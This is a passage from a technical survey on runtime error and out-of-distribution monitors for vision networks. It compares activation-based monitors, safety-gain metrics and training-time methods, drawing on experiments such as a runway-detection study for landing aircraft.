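A linear probe also can't enclose a region of normal activations. In the example with two correlated units, (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) are both abnormal, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), is normal. The probe's sum at the midpoint is the average of its sums at the two ends, so if both ends exceed the threshold, the midpoint does too. Separating the midpoint from both ends requires a curved boundary, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance, or another nonlinear classifier.

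### Comparing correct and wrong answers

SENA, a monitor for image classifiers, uses similarity instead of a learned formula. It stores representative activations from training images that the network classified correctly and from ones it misclassified, then checks which of them a new input's activations resemble. It is reported to perform comparably to other leading monitors without any unfamiliar images or manual tuning.

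*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025) extended SafetyCage in a similar way. For each class and layer, SPARDACUS finds the direction along which the activations for correct and wrong answers differ most, and judges a new input by where its activation falls along that direction. It achieved an MCC of 0.48 on handwritten digits. Its improvement over SafetyCage's 0.31 is uncertain, because the network was different and the 1,000 test images contained only about 30 errors.

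### Quantiles and decision trees

Engineers can make up for the shortage of errors by causing them deliberately. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) flipped single bits in the memory holding a network's weights and activations. They also added noise or blur to its input images, or reduced their contrast. Flipped bits typically made a few activations extremely large, while damaged images shifted many activations slightly.

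The monitor is designed to detect both patterns. It adds up the activations of each filter in a convolutional layer and takes 11 quantiles of the sums: the lowest sum, the value that 10% of the sums fall below, and so on up to the highest. It compares each quantile with its range during fault-free operation. A decision tree, which is a sequence of threshold checks, then determines whether there is a fault and what kind it is. People can read the tree to see which quantile caused an alarm.

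For the object detector YOLO, trained on everyday photographs, the full monitor used 825 quantiles from 75 layers. It detected 98.4% of the faults that changed YOLO's output, and 96.1% of its alarms were correct. With only two quantiles from two layers, these figures were 96.7% and 93.4%. In a separate comparison on road images, where the task was also to name the type of fault, 97.3% of the full tree's alarms were correct, compared with 86.0% for a simple linear-type classifier and 91.7% for the same classifier with three hidden layers added.

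Small versions of the monitor increased running time by 0.3–1.6% for object detectors, 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet. AlexNet is a small network, so the same extra work is a larger share of its running time.

This experiment had about twice as many runs with faults as without, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. The YOLO figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 8%. If one image in 1,000 had a fault, only about one alarm in 80 would be right.

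Geissler and colleagues also counted an error only if the fault had caused it. If YOLO misses a pedestrian in an undamaged image, the monitor learns to treat that image as normal. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the ordinary mistakes a working network makes.

### Judging a whole street scene

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2023), in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, trained a monitor on such ordinary mistakes. They ran an object detector on labeled street scenes and calculated its mean average precision on each image, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the detections match the labels. They counted images scoring below 0.5 as errors. A second neural network learned to predict whether an image was an error from the activations in the last layer of the detector's backbone, the part that extracts visual features.

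Because the label describes the whole image, the monitor can respond to missed objects as well as wrong detections.

Yatbaz and colleagues also tested whether the monitor works better when it ignores weak activations. They set the lowest 75% or 90% of activations in the monitor's input to zero and did not change the detector.

| Dataset | Monitor's input | AUROC | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
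| Berkeley Deep Drive | All activations | 0.779 | 24.4% |
| Berkeley Deep Drive | Strongest 25% | 0.810 | 10.7% |
| KITTI | All activations | 0.807 | 36.7% |
| KITTI | Strongest 10% | 0.841 | 49.0% |

The AUROC rose on both datasets, but on KITTI the monitor missed more errors at the threshold in use. Yatbaz and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the monitor raised, so the drop from 24.4% to 10.7% may partly reflect a stricter threshold. Another of their variants missed only 1% of the errors on KITTI, but its AUROC was 0.458, which is worse than chance, so it must have rejected nearly everything.

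### Following activations through the network

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats the activations at successive depths as a sequence. The monitor records activations at five points in a ResNet-50 and summarizes those at each point in 112 numbers. Some of these numbers come from Fourier and wavelet transforms and describe how rapidly the activations vary across the image. Others are simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A recurrent network, which handles a sequence step by step, processes the five summaries in both directions and estimates the probability of an error.

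The monitor trained first on the network's natural errors on CIFAR-10, and later also on rotated, noisy and adversarial images. It has 1.3 million parameters and takes about 15 milliseconds per image, including 13 to calculate the summaries.

Three training runs that differed only in their random starting values had AUROCs of 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962. The mean of 0.790 describes none of them well, since one run learned nothing. The rest of the evidence is also weak:

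- Removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC of the middle run from 0.909 to 0.958, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time.
- The proposed warning sign, a large change in the Fourier spectrum from one layer to the next, averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 1. If both groups follow bell curves, this sign alone has an AUROC of only about 0.54.
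- The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.505, which is surprisingly low for a network with 94% accuracy and casts doubt on the comparison.
- Both the training errors and the test errors came from the validation set, and the paper does not explain how they were kept apart.

On the smaller ResNet-18, the monitor's AUROC was 0.519. The experiment is not good evidence that spectral features detect errors until someone repeats it with a clear separation of the data.

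### Which layer to watch

Late layers have worked best for detecting errors on ordinary images. SafetyCage achieved its highest MCC with the last hidden layer. Johnsen and colleagues found that the output layer was the most valuable for SPARDACUS and that adding earlier layers did not necessarily help. This is probably because such errors involve confusing one class with another, and the late layers contain the information that decides between classes.

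The evidence is more mixed for unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues often got better results from early layers than from the last one. But *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that most networks did best near the final layer, and that switching to a single intermediate layer brought at most small, inconsistent gains.

The type of image explains some of this disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), earlier layers worked better for detecting textures and artificially corrupted images, while the final layer worked better for a set of unfamiliar objects and for artistic renderings of familiar ones. The best choice of layers also depends on the score, since using several layers helped the nearest-neighbor score but not a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

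If a hardware fault flips a bit after the watched layer, the monitor can't detect it, because the activations it reads are still correct. This is why nearly all the networks Geissler and colleagues tested needed a watched layer close to the output. Watching a second layer in the first half of the network helped distinguish damaged images from memory faults.

Designers usually need examples of expected failures to compare layers, even if the score itself needs only normal data. If they compare many layers on the final test set and report the best, the result will be too optimistic. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) describes a way to choose layers without examples of failures, for models that process both images and text. The method tries combinations of layers, always including the final one, and selects among them using only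 the scores of familiar images. Early layers were the most informative for microscope images of tissue, where fine texture matters, but not for every type of medical image.

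## How much safety does a gray-box monitor add?

An engineer can't tell from a monitor's AUROC how many wrong answers the installed monitor will let through, or how often it will reject correct ones.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics that measure this directly. Take a test set of *n* labeled inputs. For input *x*ᵢ, let *f*(*x*ᵢ) be the model's answer and *y*ᵢ the correct one, and let *m*(*x*ᵢ) be 1 if the monitor rejects the answer and 0 if it accepts it. A square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and as 0 otherwise. In their simplest form, the metrics are:

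- Safety gain: SG = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ and *m*(*x*ᵢ) = 1]
- Residual hazard: RH = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ and *m*(*x*ᵢ) = 0]
- Availability cost: AC = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and *m*(*x*ᵢ) = 1]

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor rejects 80 of those and 40 of the 800 the model gets right. The safety gain is 0.08, the residual hazard 0.12 and the availability cost 0.04. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.2. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the share of errors caught (40%), and dividing the availability cost by the model's accuracy gives the false-alarm rate (5%).

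A low availability cost is worth little without a safety gain. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that uses conditions such as the weather, the time of day and the image contrast to predict when a car's object detector will miss something. On the misses that mattered most, stopped cars straight ahead, its availability cost was 0.03, while the other trained monitors in the comparison had costs between 0.39 and 0.77. But its safety gain was zero, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been just as safe, with no availability cost. Salvi and colleagues still call their monitor an effective fault-tolerance mechanism. They argue, perhaps correctly, that there was little safety to gain because only about one image in 200 contained such a miss.

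### From single images to accidents

The simple formulas treat all wrong answers as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 sign as a 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30. Their general definitions therefore use two "returns", which add up everything that happens after the model's answer. The safety return *R*ˢ is lower if the answer leads to harm, and the mission return *R*ᴹ is lower if it keeps the system from doing its job. The three metrics are then averages over all situations in the ODD:

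- SG = average of *R*ˢ(model with monitor) − *R*ˢ(model alone)
- RH = average of *R*ˢ(perfect model) − *R*ˢ(model with monitor)
- AC = average of *R*ᴹ(model alone) − *R*ᴹ(model with monitor)

Nobody can calculate these exactly for a real car, because that would require predicting everything the car and its surroundings might do. But engineers can estimate them in a simulator. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose YOLO detector triggers the emergency brake when it finds a pedestrian in front of the car. In each run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The researchers damaged the camera images in twelve ways, including smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, at different strengths, for a total of 53 runs. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if a detected object appeared suddenly.

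| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error in an image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor does well on single images, catching about 76% of the errors and rejecting about 9% of the good images. But it prevents only half of the accidents, and the car loses 80% of its driving time. The car loses this much time because one alarm stops it for the rest of the run. A run had 220 images, and with a false-alarm rate of 9%, the first false alarm would come after about a dozen images on average if false alarms were independent. The monitor in this experiment reads no activations, but a gray-box monitor with the same false-alarm rate would have the same problem if it were connected to the brakes in the same way.

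Rejecting a good answer can also be dangerous. In another experiment, a drone has lost its position and must land in a city. One network proposes landing zones, and the monitor rechecks them at full resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones. But when Guerin and colleagues scored the place where the drone ended up, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard (a gain of 0.108, with 0.212 remaining), because it sometimes rejected the only safe zone.

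### Comparing a monitor with chance

Any monitor that rejects enough inputs will catch some errors. The natural baseline is a monitor that rejects at random. If the model's error rate is *e* and a random monitor rejects a share *r* of all inputs, its expected safety gain is *r* × *e*. Both numbers can be calculated from the three metrics, since *r* = SG + AC and *e* = SG + RH. The monitor's advantage over chance is therefore

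SG − (SG + AC) × (SG + RH).

This is the numerator of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), computed from shares instead of counts, so a random monitor has an MCC of about zero.

The baseline changes how some published results look. In a third experiment, Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with altered brightness. Both used the same algorithm to flag unusual activations, but the gray-box monitor read them from the classifier and the other read them from a separate autoencoder.

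| Monitor reads | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's activations | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.074 |
| The autoencoder's activations | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 0.158 |

The last column is calculated from the others. The gray-box monitor rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so rejecting 23% of all images at random would have done as well. The autoencoder monitor was a little better than chance, but it rejected nearly half of all images. Guerin and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the metrics and did not try to build the best possible monitors, so these results aren't evidence against gray-box monitors in general, but they do show that a safety gain should always be read together with the rejection rate.

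### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Many researchers test whether their monitors detect unfamiliar images without measuring how many of the model's errors they catch. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how safe a model would be with a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they simulated the detector by rejecting exactly those images and counted the remaining errors.

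The experiments combined each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with altered images and three with adversarial attacks. Using two networks for each combination gave 54 scenarios.

New classes are the best case for an OOD detector, because any class the model predicts for them is wrong and every rejection is therefore correct. Even then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most scenarios, because the model also misclassified familiar images, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept. When the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly.

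The 7% depends on the mix of images, and a test with a large share of unfamiliar images makes the detector look more effective. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of the images show new classes, the perfect detector catches 95% of all errors (0.5 out of 0.525). If one image in 100 shows a new class, it catches 17% (0.01 out of 0.0595). A car well tested in its own city is probably closer to the second case.

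Deciding which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) is also a problem. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps. At the second step, the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still classified more than 80% of the images correctly. Whether to call these images OOD is a subjective choice, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network's answers were right.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 scenarios, including the box monitor, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, and found that the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images differed from the ranking for detecting errors. The box monitor, for example, clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images.

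Some designers of activation monitors build them without the training images that the network misclassifies, and the same experiments support this easy improvement. It raised the share of errors caught by a simple box monitor from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no change in how many of its alarms were correct, even though one of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

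*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that evaluations still mostly treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, and argues for scoring the whole system on both together.

### Three monitors on 79 datasets

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports the most discouraging results. The study tested one monitor of each type. ALOOC reads the input and checks how well a network trained on familiar images can reconstruct it. The box monitor reads the last hidden layer, and ODIN reads the output. The 79 test datasets covered new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changes such as snow and rotation, and adversarial attacks. The table shows the MCC for detecting unfamiliar images on some of these datasets.

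| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ALOOC | Box monitor | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| German traffic signs | Adversarial attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| German traffic signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German traffic signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
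| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors are no more accurate than a random one, and a statistical test showed no significant difference among the three. There are exceptions, such as ALOOC's score of 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow, but it scored −0.28 in heavy fog, so an engineer couldn't rely on it in bad weather. The box monitor did somewhat better than chance on new classes, but it rejected every CIFAR-10 image with snow or fog, familiar or not.

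On familiar images, adding a monitor also lowered the traffic-sign classifier's MCC from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. Some drop is expected, since this test contained no unfamiliar images to catch, but one this large means that the monitors rejected many correct answers. The box monitor took 0.053 seconds per image, about 25 times as long as the classifier. Henzinger and colleagues measured a much faster check, at under a millisecond. The difference may be because Ferreira and colleagues also tried slower ways of reducing the activations to two dimensions.

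These results may not generalize. The classifier was LeNet, a small network from the 1990s with about 100,000 parameters, and a monitor can't find more in a network's activations than the network has learned. The thresholds are a bigger concern. Ferreira and colleagues set them using only familiar images, which is realistic, but at least one threshold seems to be wrong. They set ODIN's threshold to the lowest confidence seen on training images, so ODIN should have accepted nearly all familiar traffic signs, but it rejected more than 90% of them in most of the traffic-sign tests.

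ODIN's temperature of 1,000 makes such a failure easy because it pushes all softmax values close to 1 divided by the number of classes. For 43 traffic signs, that is 0.0233, and the threshold was 0.0237. A tiny shift in the scores can then switch a monitor from accepting everything to rejecting everything. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these monitors fail when engineers set them up without examples of failures, but weaker evidence that the signals they rely on are useless.

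### Tuning a monitor to a stated goal

Designers can use Monitizer (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) to set thresholds systematically for 19 published monitors. The user provides a network, a set of familiar images and a goal, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. Monitizer then tries different settings for each monitor, keeps the best and tests it on many kinds of unfamiliar images.

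In the tests, a monitor's performance on one kind of unfamiliar image was a poor guide to its performance on another. For a network that reads handwritten digits, GradNorm, a gradient-based score, detected noisy digits with an AUROC of 0.89, the highest of all monitors. For digits with inverted colors, its AUROC was 0.00, so it rated every inverted digit as more normal than the real ones.

The published table probably exaggerates such contrasts, because some scores seem to have the wrong sign. The energy score and the highest logit nearly always rank inputs in the same order, since the largest logit dominates the energy formula. Yet for Japanese characters the energy score has an AUROC of 0.82 and the highest logit has 0.18, as would happen if the sign of one score were reversed.

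A monitor's performance can also depend on the hardware it runs on, which should worry anyone who wants to certify one. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.00 for inverted digits on a GPU and 0.12 on a CPU. Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding differences of about one millionth, which can be magnified enormously when the covariance matrix is calculated.

They also tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs shown to the digit network. They tried settings at random and required each monitor to accept at least 70% of ordinary digits.

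| Monitor | Ordinary digits rejected | CIFAR-10 photographs detected | Noisy digits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29% | 99% | 29% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| Box | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 8% |

The Gaussian monitor met its goal almost perfectly, but its false-alarm rate was close to the 30% limit. It did no better than chance on noisy digits, rejecting them as often as ordinary ones. The same is true of the box monitor and nearly true of ODIN.

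The ranking changed when Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead. The energy score was then better than the Gaussian monitor at detecting noisy, blurry and rotated digits, but the Gaussian monitor was better at detecting the characters. Tuning helps with the failures that engineers expect, but they still have to decide what to tune for. Tuning by random search can also miss good settings, as probably happened with the box monitor here.

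### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues comes closer to a real safety case because it measures a gray-box monitor alongside the other checks an aircraft would have. Their detector is YOLOv5-n, the smallest YOLOv5 model. They took a version pretrained on other images and fine-tuned it on LARD, a dataset of landing approaches made with Google Earth Studio.

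Dario and colleagues kept only the 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 training images that show the runway from inside the ODD's cone of approach positions. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Pictures of the same runway look so similar that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set. The 2,212 test images each show one of another 79 runways.

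A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true rectangles is at least 70% of the area they cover together. The usual requirement is 50%. An image counts as wrong if the model misses a runway, misplaces one or detects one that isn't there. By this standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

The three monitors work in series. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor checks the image's overall appearance. Either can reject an image before the model runs. The gray-box monitor comes last because it needs the model's results. Its boxes are built from correct detections in the training images. They cover only the logits layer, the last one before the output, so the monitor uses much less of the network than a monitor of hidden layers could. The first three columns of numbers in the table are from the paper, and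 the other three are calculated from them.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 0.039 |
| Gray-box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 0.021 |
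| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 0.070 |
| ODD + gray-box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 0.056 |
| OOD + gray-box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 0.082 |

The gray-box monitor is the only one of the three that clearly beats chance at finding errors. It rejected about 234 images, of which 88 were wrong, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 47. The ODD and OOD monitors caught hardly more errors than random rejection at the same rates. That is acceptable for the ODD monitor, which exists to enforce a specification rather than predict errors. If nobody has shown that the system is safe at 6 degrees to the side, the aircraft shouldn't use it there, even if the model finds the runway.

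All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given 0.082. The combined gain is close to the sum of the individual gains, which Dario and colleagues emphasize as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but monitors that rejected images at random would also complement each other. If the three monitors rejected wrong images independently of one another, their combined gain would be about 0.102, slightly more than the measured 0.097.

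A better argument for the gray-box monitor is what it adds to the ODD and OOD monitors. It raises the gain from 0.074 to 0.097 and the cost from 0.275 to 0.311, so the system loses about 1.6 good images for each additional error it catches. Adding the OOD monitor to the ODD and gray-box monitors brings the same gain but loses 4.7 good images per additional error.

The benefit looks small when measured by the error rate of the answers that reach the receiving component. Without a monitor, 20.2% of them are wrong. With the gray-box monitor, 18.1% of the accepted answers are wrong (0.162 out of 0.894), and with all three monitors, 17.7% are.

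Missed runways may limit the gray-box monitor's result more than the logits do, because the monitor has no logits to check when a runway is missed. Dario and colleagues report a precision of 0.869 (the share of detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.781 (the share of runways found). These figures imply about 1,988 detections in 2,212 images, so at least 224 images, roughly half of all the errors, had no detection. (The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. With one runway per image, a recall of 0.781 means that at least 21.9% of images were wrong, but the reported share is 20.2%.) If the monitor accepted all the images that had no detection, it caught about 40% of the errors it could have caught.

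Those missing detections may also be less dangerous than the metrics suggest. An aircraft that gets no runway position is in much the same situation as one whose monitor has rejected the position, but the simple formulas count a missing position as a hazard and a rejected one as a safety gain.

The experiment does not compare the gray-box monitor with the simplest alternative, a threshold on the detector's own confidence for each image. That comparison would be useful because *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, in careful evaluations of classifiers, elaborate scores rarely detected a model's errors better than simple confidence scores did.

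### Why the gray-box monitor did badly on damaged images

Dario and colleagues made their second test set by damaging all 2,212 images in five ways at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor does not contribute here because the aircraft's recorded position stays the same. The residual hazard, which is not in the table, is the error rate minus the safety gain.

| Damage | Level | Model's error rate | OOD monitor: gain | OOD monitor: cost | Gray-box monitor: gain | Gray-box monitor: cost |
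|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Brightness | 2 | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.537 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| Brightness | 3 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur | 1 | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Defocus blur | 2 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Defocus blur | 3 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Fog | 1 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
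| Fog | 2 | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Fog | 3 | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur | 1 | 0.272 | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| Frosted blur | 2 | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Frosted blur | 3 | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Noise | 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |
| Noise | 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

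With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the gray-box monitor's safety gain was 0.047. The monitor caught 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the images the model got right. This was much worse than chance, since rejecting the same share of images at random would have given a gain of 0.108.

Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the model. That is surely part of the answer, but a shared weakness would normally push a monitor's performance toward chance, not far below it. Missing detections would explain the rest. Strong noise probably keeps the detector from finding any runway in most images, so the monitor has no logits to reject. In the few images where the detector still finds the runway, the logits are unusual, and the monitor rejects nearly half of these correct answers. If this is right, raising an alarm whenever the detector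 finds no runway would help a great deal, because a runway should always be in view inside the cone.

On other kinds of damage, the gray-box monitor kept some of its ability to find errors. In the heaviest fog, it caught 27% of the errors and rejected 13% of the good images.

The OOD monitor's high gains also need scrutiny, because it rejected every image with strong noise or with medium or strong defocus blur. Its gain in these conditions equals the model's error rate, as it would if the pilot had switched the system off. Rejection may be the right decision for an image full of noise, and Dario and colleagues consider the drawback acceptable because such images are rare. Frequent rejection is harder to accept in moderate fog, where the monitor rejected 79% of all images although the model was right on 74% of them.

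They recommend removing clearly abnormal images with the OOD monitor first, then using the gray-box monitor for finer decisions. In the experiment, the second step wasn't always worthwhile. For medium frosted blur, which the OOD monitor mostly let through, adding the gray-box monitor raised the gain from 0.060 to 0.112 and the cost from 0.134 to 0.214. Random rejection at the same rate would have given a gain of 0.126.

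### Is this good enough for an aircraft?

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical applications, and they call this loss of availability a major open problem for all three types of monitor. The remaining hazard is also a problem, because even with all three monitors running, the system produced wrong outputs that the monitors accepted for about one image in ten.

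For comparison, the target for large passenger aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*). The two numbers measure different things. A landing system sees many images during an approach and can ignore a single bad one, and a larger detector would make fewer mistakes. But successive images of the same runway are similar, so errors may persist from one image to the next, and nobody has measured these monitors over whole landings.

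Valentin and colleagues built a gray-box monitor that uses more of the network. The network locates the corners of the runway in an image. They break down its activations for each part of the image into combinations of 512 learned patterns. Some patterns respond to runway edges and markings, and others to haze or color. A simple classifier then uses 34 of these patterns to predict whether the network has recognized enough of the runway. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset made from a newer version of LARD.

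If that value held for real errors, and if the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the monitor could catch about 80% of errors while rejecting 5% of right answers. At the error rate of the detector that Dario and colleagues used, the safety gain would be 0.16 and the availability cost 0.04, far better than any result in their experiment. The monitor would still accept wrong answers on about 4% of images.

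## What changes if the model is retrained or modified instead?

A gray-box monitor works with whatever activations the finished model produces. Training-time methods instead change the model to provide a better warning signal. This can make errors easier to detect, but engineers have to test the changed model again.

### What training-time methods alter

SelectiveNet builds a reject option into a classifier. Besides the class, the network has a second output *g* between 0 and 1, and it abstains when *g* is below a threshold. Developers choose a target coverage *c*, the share of inputs the network should answer, and train both outputs together to minimize

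Σᵢ *ℓ*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σᵢ *g*ᵢ + λ max(0, *c* − *ḡ*)².

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the penalty for the network's answer to example *i*, and *ḡ* is the average of *g*. The left-hand term is the average penalty on the examples that the network answers, and the other term discourages it from abstaining too often. Suppose four examples have penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1. Answering all of them costs 0.6. Abstaining on the last one reduces the average to 0.1 but also reduces the coverage to 0.75. With a target of 0.8 and λ = 32, that adds 0.08, so abstaining is still worthwhile. (A third output classifies every example during training, so that the network also learns from those it rejects.)

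SelectiveNet can't be added to a finished network because it trains the prediction and selection outputs together, which shapes all the layers. If an engineer freezes the network and trains only the selection output, the result is a probe.

Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining if the developers already trained the network with dropout. Otherwise, they have to add dropout layers and should then retrain, because the weights were never adjusted for missing units.

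To build an ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting weights. An existing network can be one of them, with its weights unchanged. Using the networks' average answer as the system's output may also make the system more accurate. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that an ensemble raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.1% to 80.5%. Training and testing the ensemble took 15,380 seconds, compared with 77 seconds to test the softmax score on an existing network.

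Outlier exposure trains the network on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. For familiar images, the goal is still the right class. For the outliers, training minimizes

−(1/*K*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *K* is the number of classes and *p*ᵢ are the softmax values. If a picture of a sofa gets values of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 for "pedestrian", "car" and "cyclist", the penalty is 2.40. It is lowest, at 1.10, when all three values are equal. Engineers can fine-tune a finished network in this way, but that changes its weights.

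Good outliers for object detectors are hard to collect because a street scene can contain familiar and unfamiliar objects at once. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) creates artificial outliers from the network's activations. During training, it fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the activations of each object class, draws random points from each distribution and keeps the least probable ones. Like outlier exposure, VOS changes the network's weights, in this case by training it to separate these points from real objects by their energy scores.

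### Do training-time methods detect more?

Yang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that post-hoc methods generally did better than methods that require training. Their evidence was limited because they ran every method only once and did not test training-time methods on ImageNet.

The next version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), gave more mixed results. The researchers trained networks three times for each method on the smaller datasets and included several training-time methods on ImageNet-1K. The table shows AUROC values for detecting unfamiliar images.

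| Method | When it applies | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Post-hoc | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbor | Post-hoc | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | Post-hoc | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Extra confidence output | Training | 0.898 | 0.929 | 0.707 | 0.839 |
| LogitNorm | Training | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
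| Outlier exposure | Training | 0.948 | 0.960 | Not tested | Not tested |

ASH removes weak activations and rescales the rest before calculating a score. LogitNorm changes the training objective so that the network can't reduce its loss just by making all its logits larger. The extra confidence output is similar to SelectiveNet's second output.

Training-time methods did better on the small dataset, and post-hoc methods did better on the large one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training may need larger models or more time. A method's result on one dataset is also a poor guide to its result on another. ASH was the best method in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10.

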